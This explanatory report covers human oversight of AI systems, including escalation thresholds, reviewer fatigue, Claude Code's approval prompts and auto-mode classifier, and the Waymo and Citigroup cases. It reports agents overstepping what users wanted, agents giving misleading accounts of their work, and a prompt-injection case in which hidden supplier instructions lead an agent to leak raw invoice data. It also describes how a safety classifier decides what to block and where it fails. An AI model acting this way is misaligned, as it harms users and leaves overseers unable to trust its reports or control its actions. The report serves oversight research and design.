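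The trial also can't separate the benefit of the sorting from the benefit of the scores and marks the radiologists saw. Removing a second reader is unlikely to have raised detection, so the scores and marks probably explain the extra cancers found. The radiologists didn't simply follow the AI, though. They were told to recall women whose scans ranked in roughly the top 1% for risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, and they recalled only 38.9% of these women. Most of the radiologists were experienced, and all used the same AI system and make of scanner, so other clinics may get different results.

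A clinic that updates its AI should recheck its threshold. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that an older version gave 87.1% of screen-detected cancers a score of 10, while a newer version gave 93.5% that score. Both versions gave only about 45% of interval cancers a score of 10. If a clinic used a second reader only for scans that score 10, just one reader would therefore check the scans for most interval cancers.

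### Questions from driverless cars

Waymo's driverless taxis can ask remote staff questions during a journey. In an example from Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), a car finds cones in an unusual pattern at roadworks and asks which lane they close. A remote worker looks at live video and a 3D picture of what the car has detected, rewinds the video if necessary, and answers. Staff can also ask the car to use a particular lane or propose a path. The car keeps using its own sensors while it waits, so it may resolve the problem before anyone replies, and it can reject the advice it gets.

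According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote staff were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. They respond to requests and don't continuously monitor the cars. A car that misjudges a situation with full confidence won't send them a request, just as the refund AI won't escalate the headphone returns.

Level 2 driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake under a driver's supervision, need much more from a person. The driver must watch constantly and be ready to take control at any moment. At 65 miles an hour, a driver who needs five seconds to work out what is happening will travel nearly 480 feet in that time. Bainbridge's plant operators had the same difficulty with alarms. An escalation is much safer when the system can cope with getting no reply. Waymo's remote worker has a specific question to answer, and the car can stop if the answer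 is late.

Critics doubt that the division is this clear. Koopman's *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* suggests that a car asking for help could count as Level 2 for a few tens of seconds, which would make the remote worker responsible for supervising it. All seven companies that Senator Markey's office questioned in 2026 claimed that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but the office noted that a federal investigation of a Waymo incident casts doubt on this. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven disclosed how often their vehicles need help. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell how much of the driving depends on people.

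Remote advice also has limits in an emergency, when someone may need to move a car at once. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only a specialist team in the United States could move a stopped vehicle.

### When too many questions arrive at once

One worker can serve 43 cars only if the cars need help at different times. On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a person that it is safe to go, and wait for the reply. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's utilities regulator that requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 p.m. Replies slowed, and some cars waiting at intersections added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55.

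Between noon and 11 p.m. the fleet made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area, and the cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of them. The count includes ordinary traffic delays, so not all of the stops involved dark signals. Still, hundreds of cars stopping to ask a cautious question can block streets, even if one car doing so would do no harm.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in such requests, and staff can now mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. The refund desk could do the same when a carrier's tracking system fails. One person can establish that the tracking data are wrong and tell the AI to disregard them, so that clerks don't have to review thousands of uncertain refund requests.

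If a surge has no single cause, the desk has to ration its reviews. Suppose 3,000 requests a week are above the 4.4% threshold and clerks can review only 1,000. If the rest wait, the backlog will reach 4,000 after two weeks, and a new request will wait four weeks. If clerks hurry through all 3,000, they will catch a smaller share of the errors.

The desk does better by reviewing the riskiest 1,000. If the least risky of those has a 10% chance of error, reviewing it saves $4.50. A request that would save less should not take its place, so the threshold is effectively 10% until the surge ends. For the other 2,000, the desk must choose between making the customer wait and letting the AI's decision take effect. A later review would gain at most $2.50 after its $2 cost. If each hour of delay costs ten cents in goodwill, a wait of more than 25 hours uses up that gain, and the desk should let the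 AI decide. Fraud accusations should wait however long the queue is, because the desk reserves those for people.

### Checks during a long task

Long tasks also raise the question of when an agent should ask the user. Many agents run to the end and leave the user to check the result. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) watched eight people supervise agents this way. When the result looked wrong, participants typically went back through the history to find the first bad step, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid everything from there.

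Suppose a task has ten steps of 20 seconds each and the agent makes a mistake in step 2. If the user checks only at the end, the agent runs ten steps and then redoes nine, which takes 380 seconds. If the user also checks after step 5, the agent runs five steps, redoes four and then runs the last five, which takes 280 seconds. If the mistake is in step 10, the extra check saves no time.

Zhou and colleagues wrote a program that finds the schedule of checks with the lowest expected total time. It works backwards from the last step. For each place where the next check could go, it adds the time the check takes to the expected time for finding and redoing a mistake.

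They tested the schedules on 48 people supervising a simulated agent that shopped, edited images or played a cooking game. Intermediate checks cut the average time by 13.54%, from 265 seconds to 229. People finished about 29% faster when the error came early, but 4.5% slower when it came late. Thirty-nine of the 48 preferred the intermediate checks.

Every task in that comparison contained an error, so the 13.54% saving applies to runs that go wrong. The researchers also set the schedules for an agent that gets each step right 87.5% to 93% of the time and completes only about a third of tasks without a mistake. An agent that gets 99.5% of steps right would complete 94% of twelve-step tasks without a mistake, and most intermediate checks would waste the user's time. Zhou and colleagues recommend estimating reliability from real use, because benchmark scores can make an agent look better than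 it is.

Their model accounts only for time, but a wrong payment or a deleted file can do far more harm than the minutes lost redoing the step. They suggest that future versions require a check before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is.

### Taking control back after a mistake

An agent that has just made one mistake may be more likely to make another. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that tried to read a file from the wrong location and later reported that a setup step was missing, although it had already seen code containing that step. A false belief can stay in the agent's working notes and mislead it again.

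They represent this with a Hawkes process, a model in which each incident temporarily raises the rate of further incidents. Suppose the refund AI's usual error rate is 3%, and a confirmed error adds six percentage points, an increase that halves every hour. The rate is 9% just after the error, 6% an hour later and 4.5% after two hours. Clerks should then review every request for a little over two hours, until the rate falls below 4.4%, even though the average request normally isn't worth reviewing.

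Yan and colleagues found that using earlier incidents improved predictions of later ones in two sets of agent records. One set had only 52 incidents in its test sessions, and they call the analysis exploratory. They then trained a controller to choose when a person should take over and how carefully that person should check. In simulation, the controller scored better than leaving either the AI or the person in charge throughout, on a measure that combined work quality, risk and the cost of supervision. When the AI started in control, the person was in charge 0.9% of the time if errors triggered few further errors, 46.4% at the standard setting, and 73.6% if they triggered many.

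The simulator assumes that human checking slows the spread of errors and that the supervisor learns of each incident promptly, so its results can't show that real supervisors would achieve this. The evidence does support the simpler practice of checking the agent's next few steps more closely after a fresh error.

### From approving to monitoring

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at when Claude Code stops to ask and when users interrupt it. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns (a turn is the work Claude does before it stops), Claude most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). It also stopped to clarify a vague request (13%), to request missing passwords or access (12%), and to get approval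 for an action (11%). Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

Many of these questions concern preferences that only the user knows, and the escalation formula applies to them too. If the user is equally likely to want either of two designs, and a wrong guess means ten minutes of rework, asking saves five minutes on average and is worth a one-minute interruption. If the rework would take only one minute, the agent should pick a design without asking. Anthropic can't tell how often Claude gets this right, and acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

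As users gained experience, they became less likely to approve each action but more likely to interrupt. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those with around 750. Experienced users interrupted in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic attributes this to beginners approving each action beforehand, which leaves them little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

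Other explanations are possible. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more correction, and the product requires approvals until the user changes the settings. An interruption doesn't show that the user caught the mistakes that mattered. Claude itself classified the reasons for stops and interruptions, and Anthropic's privacy rules prevented its researchers from reading the sessions.

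Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. In the permissions experiment with 18 simulated actions, people who approved each one blocked more overreach than people who relied on standing rules, which is some reason to be cautious about that conclusion. But a coding agent may take hundreds of actions in a session, and few people would read the last approval request as carefully as the first. Software is also unusually easy to monitor because users can run the code and see whether it works. Anthropic expects the move away from approvals to be slower, or to take another form, in fields where checking the work requires as much expertise as doing it.

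## Making human review catch errors

The refund desk saved money by having clerks review its 1,000 riskiest requests, but the calculation assumed that clerks catch 90% of the errors they see. Those requests contain 180 of the AI's 300 weekly errors, and reviewing them costs $2,000 however well the clerks do it. The weekly total therefore depends heavily on the detection rate:

| Detection rate | Errors caught | Errors left | Weekly total |
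|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 162 | 138 | $8,900 |
| 50% | 90 | 210 | $12,500 |
| 22% | 40 | 260 | $15,000 |
| 20% | 36 | 264 | $15,200 |

Without reviews, the errors cost $15,000. The reviews break even at a detection rate (d) of about 22%, where 180 × d × $50 = $2,000. At 20%, the shop loses $200 a week on reviews that miss most of the errors, and its managers may take fewer precautions elsewhere because they believe someone is checking.

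### Why people approve without checking

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two kinds of error that automation bias can cause. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong recommendation. For example, a clerk might refuse an honest customer because the AI recommended it. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. A clerk might pay for a "broken" vase without opening the photograph that shows it intact. Earlier studies found that complex tasks and time pressure can make people rely too much on automation, while having to answer to others for a decision reduces the bias.

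Reviewers can become habituated to approving requests even if they don't trust the AI. Someone who has approved 40 harmless requests may approve the next one before reading it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) calls this approval fatigue and warns that careless approvals can also distort the AI's training if developers use them as data.

Anchoring affects even reviewers who stop to think. Suppose a clerk would normally refund $60 for a scratched table. If the screen shows the AI's suggestion of $20, the clerk may start from that figure and settle on $30.

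Reviewers often don't realise they have missed something. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short Python tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. The instructions had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects. In 79% of cases where they failed to fix the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

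The time people spent on a task was a better sign than their confidence of whether they had fixed the defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes where they didn't, though part of that gap is presumably the time needed to make the fix. The six Python beginners fixed 17% of the defects and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%, but these groups are small. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

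### Claude Code's approval prompts

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked users for permission before it ran most commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users rejected only 3% of these requests, but 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval.

The 3% doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are probably safe. People may also reject a plan without finding an error in it, because they prefer another approach. But many users were clearly tired of the prompts. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that let Claude run practically any command without asking.

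Auto mode replaces most of the prompts with a classifier, an AI model that decides whether to allow an action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original design, in which file reads and edits inside the project go ahead without a check. For other actions, a fast first stage blocks anything suspicious, and a slower second stage reconsiders what the first one blocked. The classifier sees the user's messages and Claude's commands but not Claude's explanations, so those explanations can't persuade it to make a bad decision. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

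To compare auto mode with human review, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. The testers rejected it in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

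Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers rejected six that auto mode allowed. If both had checked every command, together they would have stopped 943, only six more than auto mode alone. At least for these commands, adding ordinary human approval to the automated check would have achieved very little.

Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate didn't change. The decline fits habituation, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

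Anthropic's testers did far worse than the people in Yan's permissions experiment, who blocked about 60% of an assistant's overreach when each action needed their approval. Yan's participants had only 18 actions to judge and nothing else to do. Anthropic's testers were trying to finish a programming task, and each prompt delayed them.

Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a bad command couldn't damage anything of their own, and people may be more careful with their own files. Auto mode also missed 116 of the commands (11%), even though all of them were supposed to be clearly dangerous.

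An earlier version of auto mode's classifier did worse on real cases. Anthropic's engineers collected 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them. In most of the misses they examined, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. It blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. The engineers wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully.

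Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

In his blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Simon Willison (2026) accepted that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant approvals. But he pointed to the 11% and asked for more independent confirmation, especially of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. He doubted that any version of auto mode could stop an agent from installing a malicious package by following a project's ordinary-looking setup instructions. He would rather run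 agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That can be reasonable despite the 13.6%, since someone who reviews two such changes a week can give each one far more attention than the testers gave each prompt. The study doesn't measure how well people catch errors under those conditions.

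### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London brokerage meant to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for their value, creating an order for $444 billion. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the FCA, one of the two British regulators that fined the firm, the trader then checked the order's size in only one field. A price feed was down, so the software multiplied 58 million by a default price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked right.

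A pop-up listed 711 warnings, but only 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without reading them all. Hard limits on individual orders still removed $248 billion. A second pop-up showed that the rest was worth about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The firm sold $1.4 billion of shares in about 14 minutes before the trader noticed and cancelled the order. It lost $48 million, and the two regulators' fines totalled £61.6 million, according to the Bank of England in 2024.

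The long list of warnings made the important ones harder to find. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) shows that 65 of the 711 warnings were about hard limits, which the trader couldn't override anyway. The warning about the order's total value didn't give the amount, because market data were missing. Both regulators criticised software that let traders dismiss the warnings without reading them.

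But a clearer warning might not have been enough. The second pop-up was short and gave the right figure, and the trader approved that too, perhaps because seeing −58,000,000 had already been reassuring. As at Knight Capital, a hard limit on the total would have stopped the error whether or not anyone was paying attention. Citigroup had introduced one at its New York desk in 2013 but hadn't extended it to London.

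### Screeners who resisted wrong scores

Screeners at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were much better at resisting a computer's mistakes. They decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect warrants an investigation. From August 2016, software gave them a risk score from 1 to 20. If it scored a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or higher, it labelled the investigation mandatory, and the screener needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

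A fault then gave the software some wrong information, such as zeros in place of a family's real history. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores screeners had seen and the decisions they had made. Screeners investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those labelled by mistake.

Screeners corrected more strongly for scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. More than half of the investigated cases with underestimated scores led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases. This suggests that screeners had noticed real risks that the displayed scores did not reflect.

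The screeners paid some attention to the software. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58% of the cases that would have qualified as mandatory, and afterwards 71%. But they still investigated most of the wrongly labelled cases, sometimes perhaps for good reasons unrelated to the score. Many of the scoring errors were also small, and the recalculated score was only an estimate of risk.

The screeners had information that didn't depend on the score: they knew what the caller had reported, and they could look up the family's records, which were correct even when the software's inputs weren't. They had also learned to make these decisions before the software was introduced. De-Arteaga and colleagues think both advantages mattered, but they couldn't test either one, and they question whether screeners hired later would do as well. Judging each case was also the screeners' main task, while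 an approval prompt interrupted the testers' main task.

For the refund desk, this suggests showing clerks the customer's message, photographs and delivery record as well as the AI's summary. New clerks should practise deciding requests without the AI before they start reviewing its decisions.

### Judging first, and reviewing in batches

In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues list more than 20 ways to help reviewers. They draw on earlier research and don't test the measures themselves.

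To prevent anchoring, reviewers can record their own decision before they see the AI's. Suppose clerks who do this disagree with 80% of the AI's errors and 5% of its correct decisions. Among the 1,000 riskiest requests, they would disagree with 144 of the 180 errors and 41 of the 820 correct decisions. A second clerk could then look closely at those 185 requests, 78% of which the AI would have decided wrongly.

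Deciding before seeing the AI's suggestion takes longer than approving it, and Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. The method suits decisions with short answers, but it is impractical for reviewing code because the reviewer would have to write a whole program before judging an agent's version.

An agent can reduce habituation by finishing a larger piece of work and having a person review it all at once. Claude Code users' greater willingness to reject plans fits the idea that people think more carefully when they have a few substantial reviews, though it isn't a test of batching. But a batch can hide a problem, as Citigroup's pop-up did, so the total and the most serious warnings should come first. Batching is safe only if the agent can work on a draft that a person can still reject.

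Reviewing a plan may prevent errors without making people better at catching the ones that remain. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise an agent on live websites under four oversight strategies. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but people's ability to stop such actions once they were visible improved less. Whether people intervened seemed to depend partly on whether they could recognise that a risky moment needed their judgement.

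### Showing consequences

An approval request can look harmless because the problem lies in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni et al., 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice data into a report. The agent then asks for permission to send the report to the auditor. The recipient and file name are fine, so the user can't see the problem from the request alone.

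Hossain and colleagues tested four ways of presenting such requests, each with 20 volunteers. Every volunteer judged six safe and six unsafe requests.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
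| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice example, the last version told reviewers that the attachment came from raw invoice data and that approving the request would send it to the auditor. It left them to decide whether this broke the user's instructions. After statistical adjustment, the approval rate for unsafe requests was 7.9 percentage points lower with this version than with the log. The 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, so the study doesn't establish that stating the consequence helped. Most of the improvement over a short description came from giving reviewers more information.

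At the median speeds, reviewing 100 requests would take about 27 minutes with short descriptions and 55 minutes with consequence statements. Few people would keep that up all day, so a detailed display works best for a small number of important approvals. Real reviewers may also do worse than the volunteers, who saw an unsafe request half the time and so had good reason to stay alert.

A longer account of what the agent did can be less useful. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check a Microsoft web agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants could read a list of the agent's steps and see its screenshots. One task was for the agent to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave the wrong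 answer. In six of them, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price that it couldn't find, and only three participants noticed.

In the second study, participants recognised the agent's wrong answers 39% of the time when shown a flowchart of its steps and 65% of the time when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said the process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show sensible steps without showing that the agent carried one of them out badly. However, the summaries covered different tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

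In the third study, the researchers used a new display that linked the requirements and assumptions directly to the evidence. People who correctly identified a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one. But overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the old, which the researchers didn't consider a meaningful difference in such a small study. When people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. A company that judged the new display by speed and confidence would have considered it a success, even though it may not have helped people catch more errors.

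### Rotation, separate roles and planted errors

Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks and rotating people between tasks because attention fades. The share of dangerous commands that testers caught fell from 17% to 5%, which supports this concern but doesn't show that a break would restore their attention. Even if rotation had kept every tester as alert as at the start of a session, they would still have missed about 83% of the commands.

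They also recommend that reviewers not benefit from approving the work. Anthropic's testers needed Claude to continue so they could finish their own task, and Citigroup's trader was checking their own order. At the refund desk, paying clerks per completed review gives them a reason to approve quickly.

A separate reviewer also needs time and clear responsibility. Citigroup had other staff monitoring trades, but on the day of the error the usual team had handed its work to a desk that mainly served outside clients. That desk received 284 alerts about oversized orders and didn't escalate them. Another team's system filtered out most of the alerts, and that team's email arrived 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

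Planted errors are known mistakes that a manager mixes into the work to see whether reviewers catch them. They may also keep people alert, but perhaps not for long. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly. When one correct task came in between, they fixed one of 11. The 11 tasks came from six people, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that an occasional reminder won't keep reviewers careful for a whole day.

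Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, that managers may use the data for other purposes, and that reviewers may work towards the measure instead of its purpose. For example, if every planted error is an absurdly large refund, clerks will learn to look for large refunds. The shop should tell clerks that it plants errors and why, and vary the kinds it uses.

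### Measuring the detection rate

To measure its detection rate, the refund desk can take old requests with well-established answers, attach wrong decisions to them and put them in the review queue. The payment software must prevent those decisions from taking effect. Suppose the desk plants 50 errors over a month and clerks catch 34, or 68%. A rough 95% interval is

0.68 ± 1.96 × √(0.68 × 0.32 ÷ 50) = 0.68 ± 0.13

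or 55% to 81%. The Wilson method, which is more reliable for small samples, gives about 54% to 79%.

That estimate is precise enough to decide whether the reviews are worth their cost, since even 54% is far above the break-even rate of 22%. After the $2,000 cost of reviewing, the desk saves between $2,860 and $5,110 a week. Estimates for individual clerks are too imprecise to compare, because a clerk who catches seven of ten planted errors could have a true detection rate from 40% to 89%.

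The desk can also look for fatigue by planting half of the errors early in shifts and half late. If clerks catch 20 of 25 early errors and 14 of 25 late ones, their catch rate has fallen from 80% to 56%. The 95% interval for the fall runs from about −1 to 49 percentage points, so the desk should collect more data before it changes the clerks' hours.

Clerks could catch every planted error by overturning every decision. The desk therefore also needs to show them old requests with correct decisions and count how many of these they wrongly overturn. For the same reason, Hossain and colleagues reported approvals of both safe and unsafe requests.

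Planted errors may be easier to spot than the AI's real ones. To check, an experienced employee can redo some of the requests where clerks accepted the AI's decision, without seeing what the AI or the clerk decided. Suppose clerks review 1,000 decisions, correctly overturn 90 and accept the other 910. The employee rechecks a random 200 of those 910 and finds 20 errors, which implies about 91 errors among all 910. So clerks caught about 90 of 181 real errors, or 50%, and the desk should use that figure instead of the 68% from planted errors.

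If the real rate is below 22%, the desk can give clerks better evidence and fewer requests, then measure again. If that doesn't work, it should stop paying for these reviews and test an automated check instead, except where the law requires human review.

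## Returning results to the people who set strategy

Checking the refund clerks' work can show that they miss half of the AI's errors, but this helps only if the result reaches someone who can act on it. A clerk can pay a customer whom the AI wrongly refused, but only a manager can change the return window, the AI's instructions or the carrier that delivers the parcels.

### From one case to the policy

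Suppose a customer complains that the AI refused her refund because the carrier had recorded her parcel as delivered. A feedback procedure that can turn her complaint into a better policy has five steps:

1. **Record the decision and its reason.** When the AI refuses the refund, the software saves the evidence, the rule the AI applied and the version of the policy in force.
2. **Observe the outcome.** A clerk phones the carrier and learns that the driver left the parcel in a locker with a broken door.
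3. **Attribute it.** The clerk works out whether the error came from bad data, a misreading by the AI, or the rule. Here the AI followed the rule, which treats a locker like a front door.
4. **Report it to someone who can change the rule.** The manager in charge of returns gets the finding, along with the number of similar refusals.
5. **Check the change.** If the manager changes the rule, someone compares the errors with and without the change.

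Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents can give misleading accounts of what they did, so the record should include more than the AI's own explanation.

Paying a customer who complains fixes her case but doesn't change the rule that wrongly refused her. If the rule wrongly refuses 100 customers in a week and only 30% of them complain, paying everyone who complains still leaves 70 without their money.

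But one wrong refusal doesn't prove the rule is bad. Suppose treating locker deliveries as complete blocks 40 false claims a week and refuses 10 honest ones. At $50 each, the rule prevents $2,000 of errors and causes $500. The manager should probably keep it, pay the honest customers who come forward, and look for a narrower version, such as an exception for lockers with reported faults. The manager can't tell from one complaint whether the rule prevents more errors than it causes, because that depends on the other 49 cases.

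### When people can learn from results

People don't always learn from the results they get. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) examines when a professional's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, and Klein had studied skilled firefighters, but they agreed on the conditions. The environment must be regular enough for the same signs to come before the same outcomes. People also need long practice, with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

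Nurses in neonatal intensive care worked in such conditions, and some could detect a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. Experts who made long-term political forecasts did not, and they did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

People can also be skilled at only part of their job. Kahneman and Klein note that auditors who are good with hard figures, such as unpaid invoices, may be much worse at recognising signs of fraud. A refund clerk who miscalculates an amount will probably hear about it within days. But a clerk who accuses a customer of fraud learns little from the customer's denial, because a guilty customer would deny it too.

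People can even learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so infected them. His predictions kept coming true, which could only make him more confident.

At the refund desk, managers make the decisions that are hardest to learn from. The AI handles thousands of similar requests a week, while managers change the policy a few times a year and wait months for the results. By then, a new supplier or a rival's sale may also have changed the number of returns. Managers therefore have little chance to develop reliable intuition about policy, so they need records and tests.

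Statistics may not change their minds, though. As a psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training. Results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he still felt sure he understood each candidate. Before seeing results, managers can agree on which ones would make them change a rule, so that they are less likely to explain those results away.

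### Outcomes that nobody sees

A court learns whether a defendant will miss a hearing only if the judge releases the defendant. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses this example to describe data in which the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. The observed cases aren't a random sample, so a system that looks accurate on them may be much worse, or better, on the rest.

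D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting the same problem while advising a company that made small loans. When an officer approved a loan that the AI would have refused, the company could learn from the repayment record which of them was right. It had no such record when an officer refused a loan that the AI would have approved. The lender loses money on a bad loan and can see the loss, whereas turning away a reliable borrower harms the borrower in a way that the lender's accounts don't show.

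Suppose officers refuse 300 of 1,000 applicants, and the AI would have lent to 100 of those 300. Switching to the AI would add 100 errors if all 100 would have defaulted, and remove 100 if all would have repaid. The lender's records can't narrow this range, however many years they cover.

Lakkaraju and colleagues' method, contraction, relies on some people being more lenient than others. Suppose two officers each get 1,000 applications at random, and one approves 800 while the other approves 600. The lender takes the lenient officer's 800 loans and has the AI reject the 200 it considers riskiest. The lender knows whether borrowers repaid the remaining 600, so it can compare their default rate with that of the strict officer's 600. The method can't test an AI that would approve more loans than the most lenient officer did.

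To find out whether the AI's advice improves officers' decisions, the lender can randomly assign some applications to officers who see the advice and others to officers who don't. D'Amour explains that a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues can then measure the difference in quality between the two groups' decisions, even though the outcomes for refused applicants are missing. The method can only give a range for how well the AI would do alone. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gets exact estimates by adding assumptions. One is that, among cases with the same recorded details, those with missing outcomes don't differ systematically from the rest. This assumption fails if an officer refuses applicants because of something they said in the interview that wasn't recorded.

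The refund desk also sees only some of its errors. Suppose the AI makes 10,000 decisions, all of which take effect, and wrongly refuses 100 refunds and wrongly grants 200, an error rate of 3%. If 30% of the wrongly refused customers complain and no one else does, a dashboard that counts justified complaints shows 30 errors, or 0.3%. It misses 70 wrong refusals and all 200 wrongly granted refunds.

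Like the measure that penalised reopened requests, the dashboard would also look better if the AI simply granted more undeserved refunds.

### Records that confirm earlier decisions

A decision can also determine where people look for evidence next. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies this by modeling software that decides where to send police.

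The model is an urn with red balls for area A and black balls for area B. Each day someone draws a ball, sends the only officer to that area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn, so police return more often to an area the more crime they have found there.

If a visit to area A has a 10% chance of finding a crime and a visit to area B has an 11% chance, dividing patrols in proportion to crime would send about 48% of them to A. Ensign and colleagues proved that in their model A's share eventually falls to zero. If the two areas have equal crime rates, the final split depends on chance and on the balls in the urn at the start. With one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely.

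Reports from residents help because they come from both areas, wherever the officer goes. If reports and police discoveries count equally, and both reflect the true crime rates, the researchers' formula gives area A 46.4% of patrols, close to the correct 47.6%. The runaway effect is therefore much weaker when a system has good evidence that doesn't depend on its own decisions. But the researchers suspect that assuming reports reflect true crime rates makes the results look too good, because real reporting varies by area and type of crime.

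Their remedy gives each discovered crime less weight the more often police visit the area. They tested it on an implementation of PredPol, a commercial program, using estimates of drug use in Oakland. Two districts should have received 56.7% and 43.3% of patrols. The program's allocations varied widely between runs without the correction, but stayed around those shares with it. These were simulations, so they don't show how much any real police force misdirected its patrols.

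The refund desk could create the same problem with its fraud checks. Suppose staff open 900 returned parcels from the north and 100 from the south, and find 45 empty boxes from the north and five from the south. If the AI learns from the raw counts, it will rate northern customers nine times as suspicious as southern ones, and staff will open even more of their parcels. Dividing by the number of parcels opened gives 5% for both regions. The desk therefore needs to record every parcel it opens, including those with nothing wrong, and to keep opening some from customers it considers safe.

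### Advertising tests that compare different people

In an A/B test, an advertising platform randomly divides users into those who may see ad A and those who may see ad B. Its software then chooses which users in each group actually see the ad, favouring people it expects to respond. *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong* (Braun and Schwartz, 2024) explains that the two audiences can therefore differ even though the original groups were random, which researchers call divergent delivery. A company that compares the results may be measuring differences between the audiences as well as between the ads.

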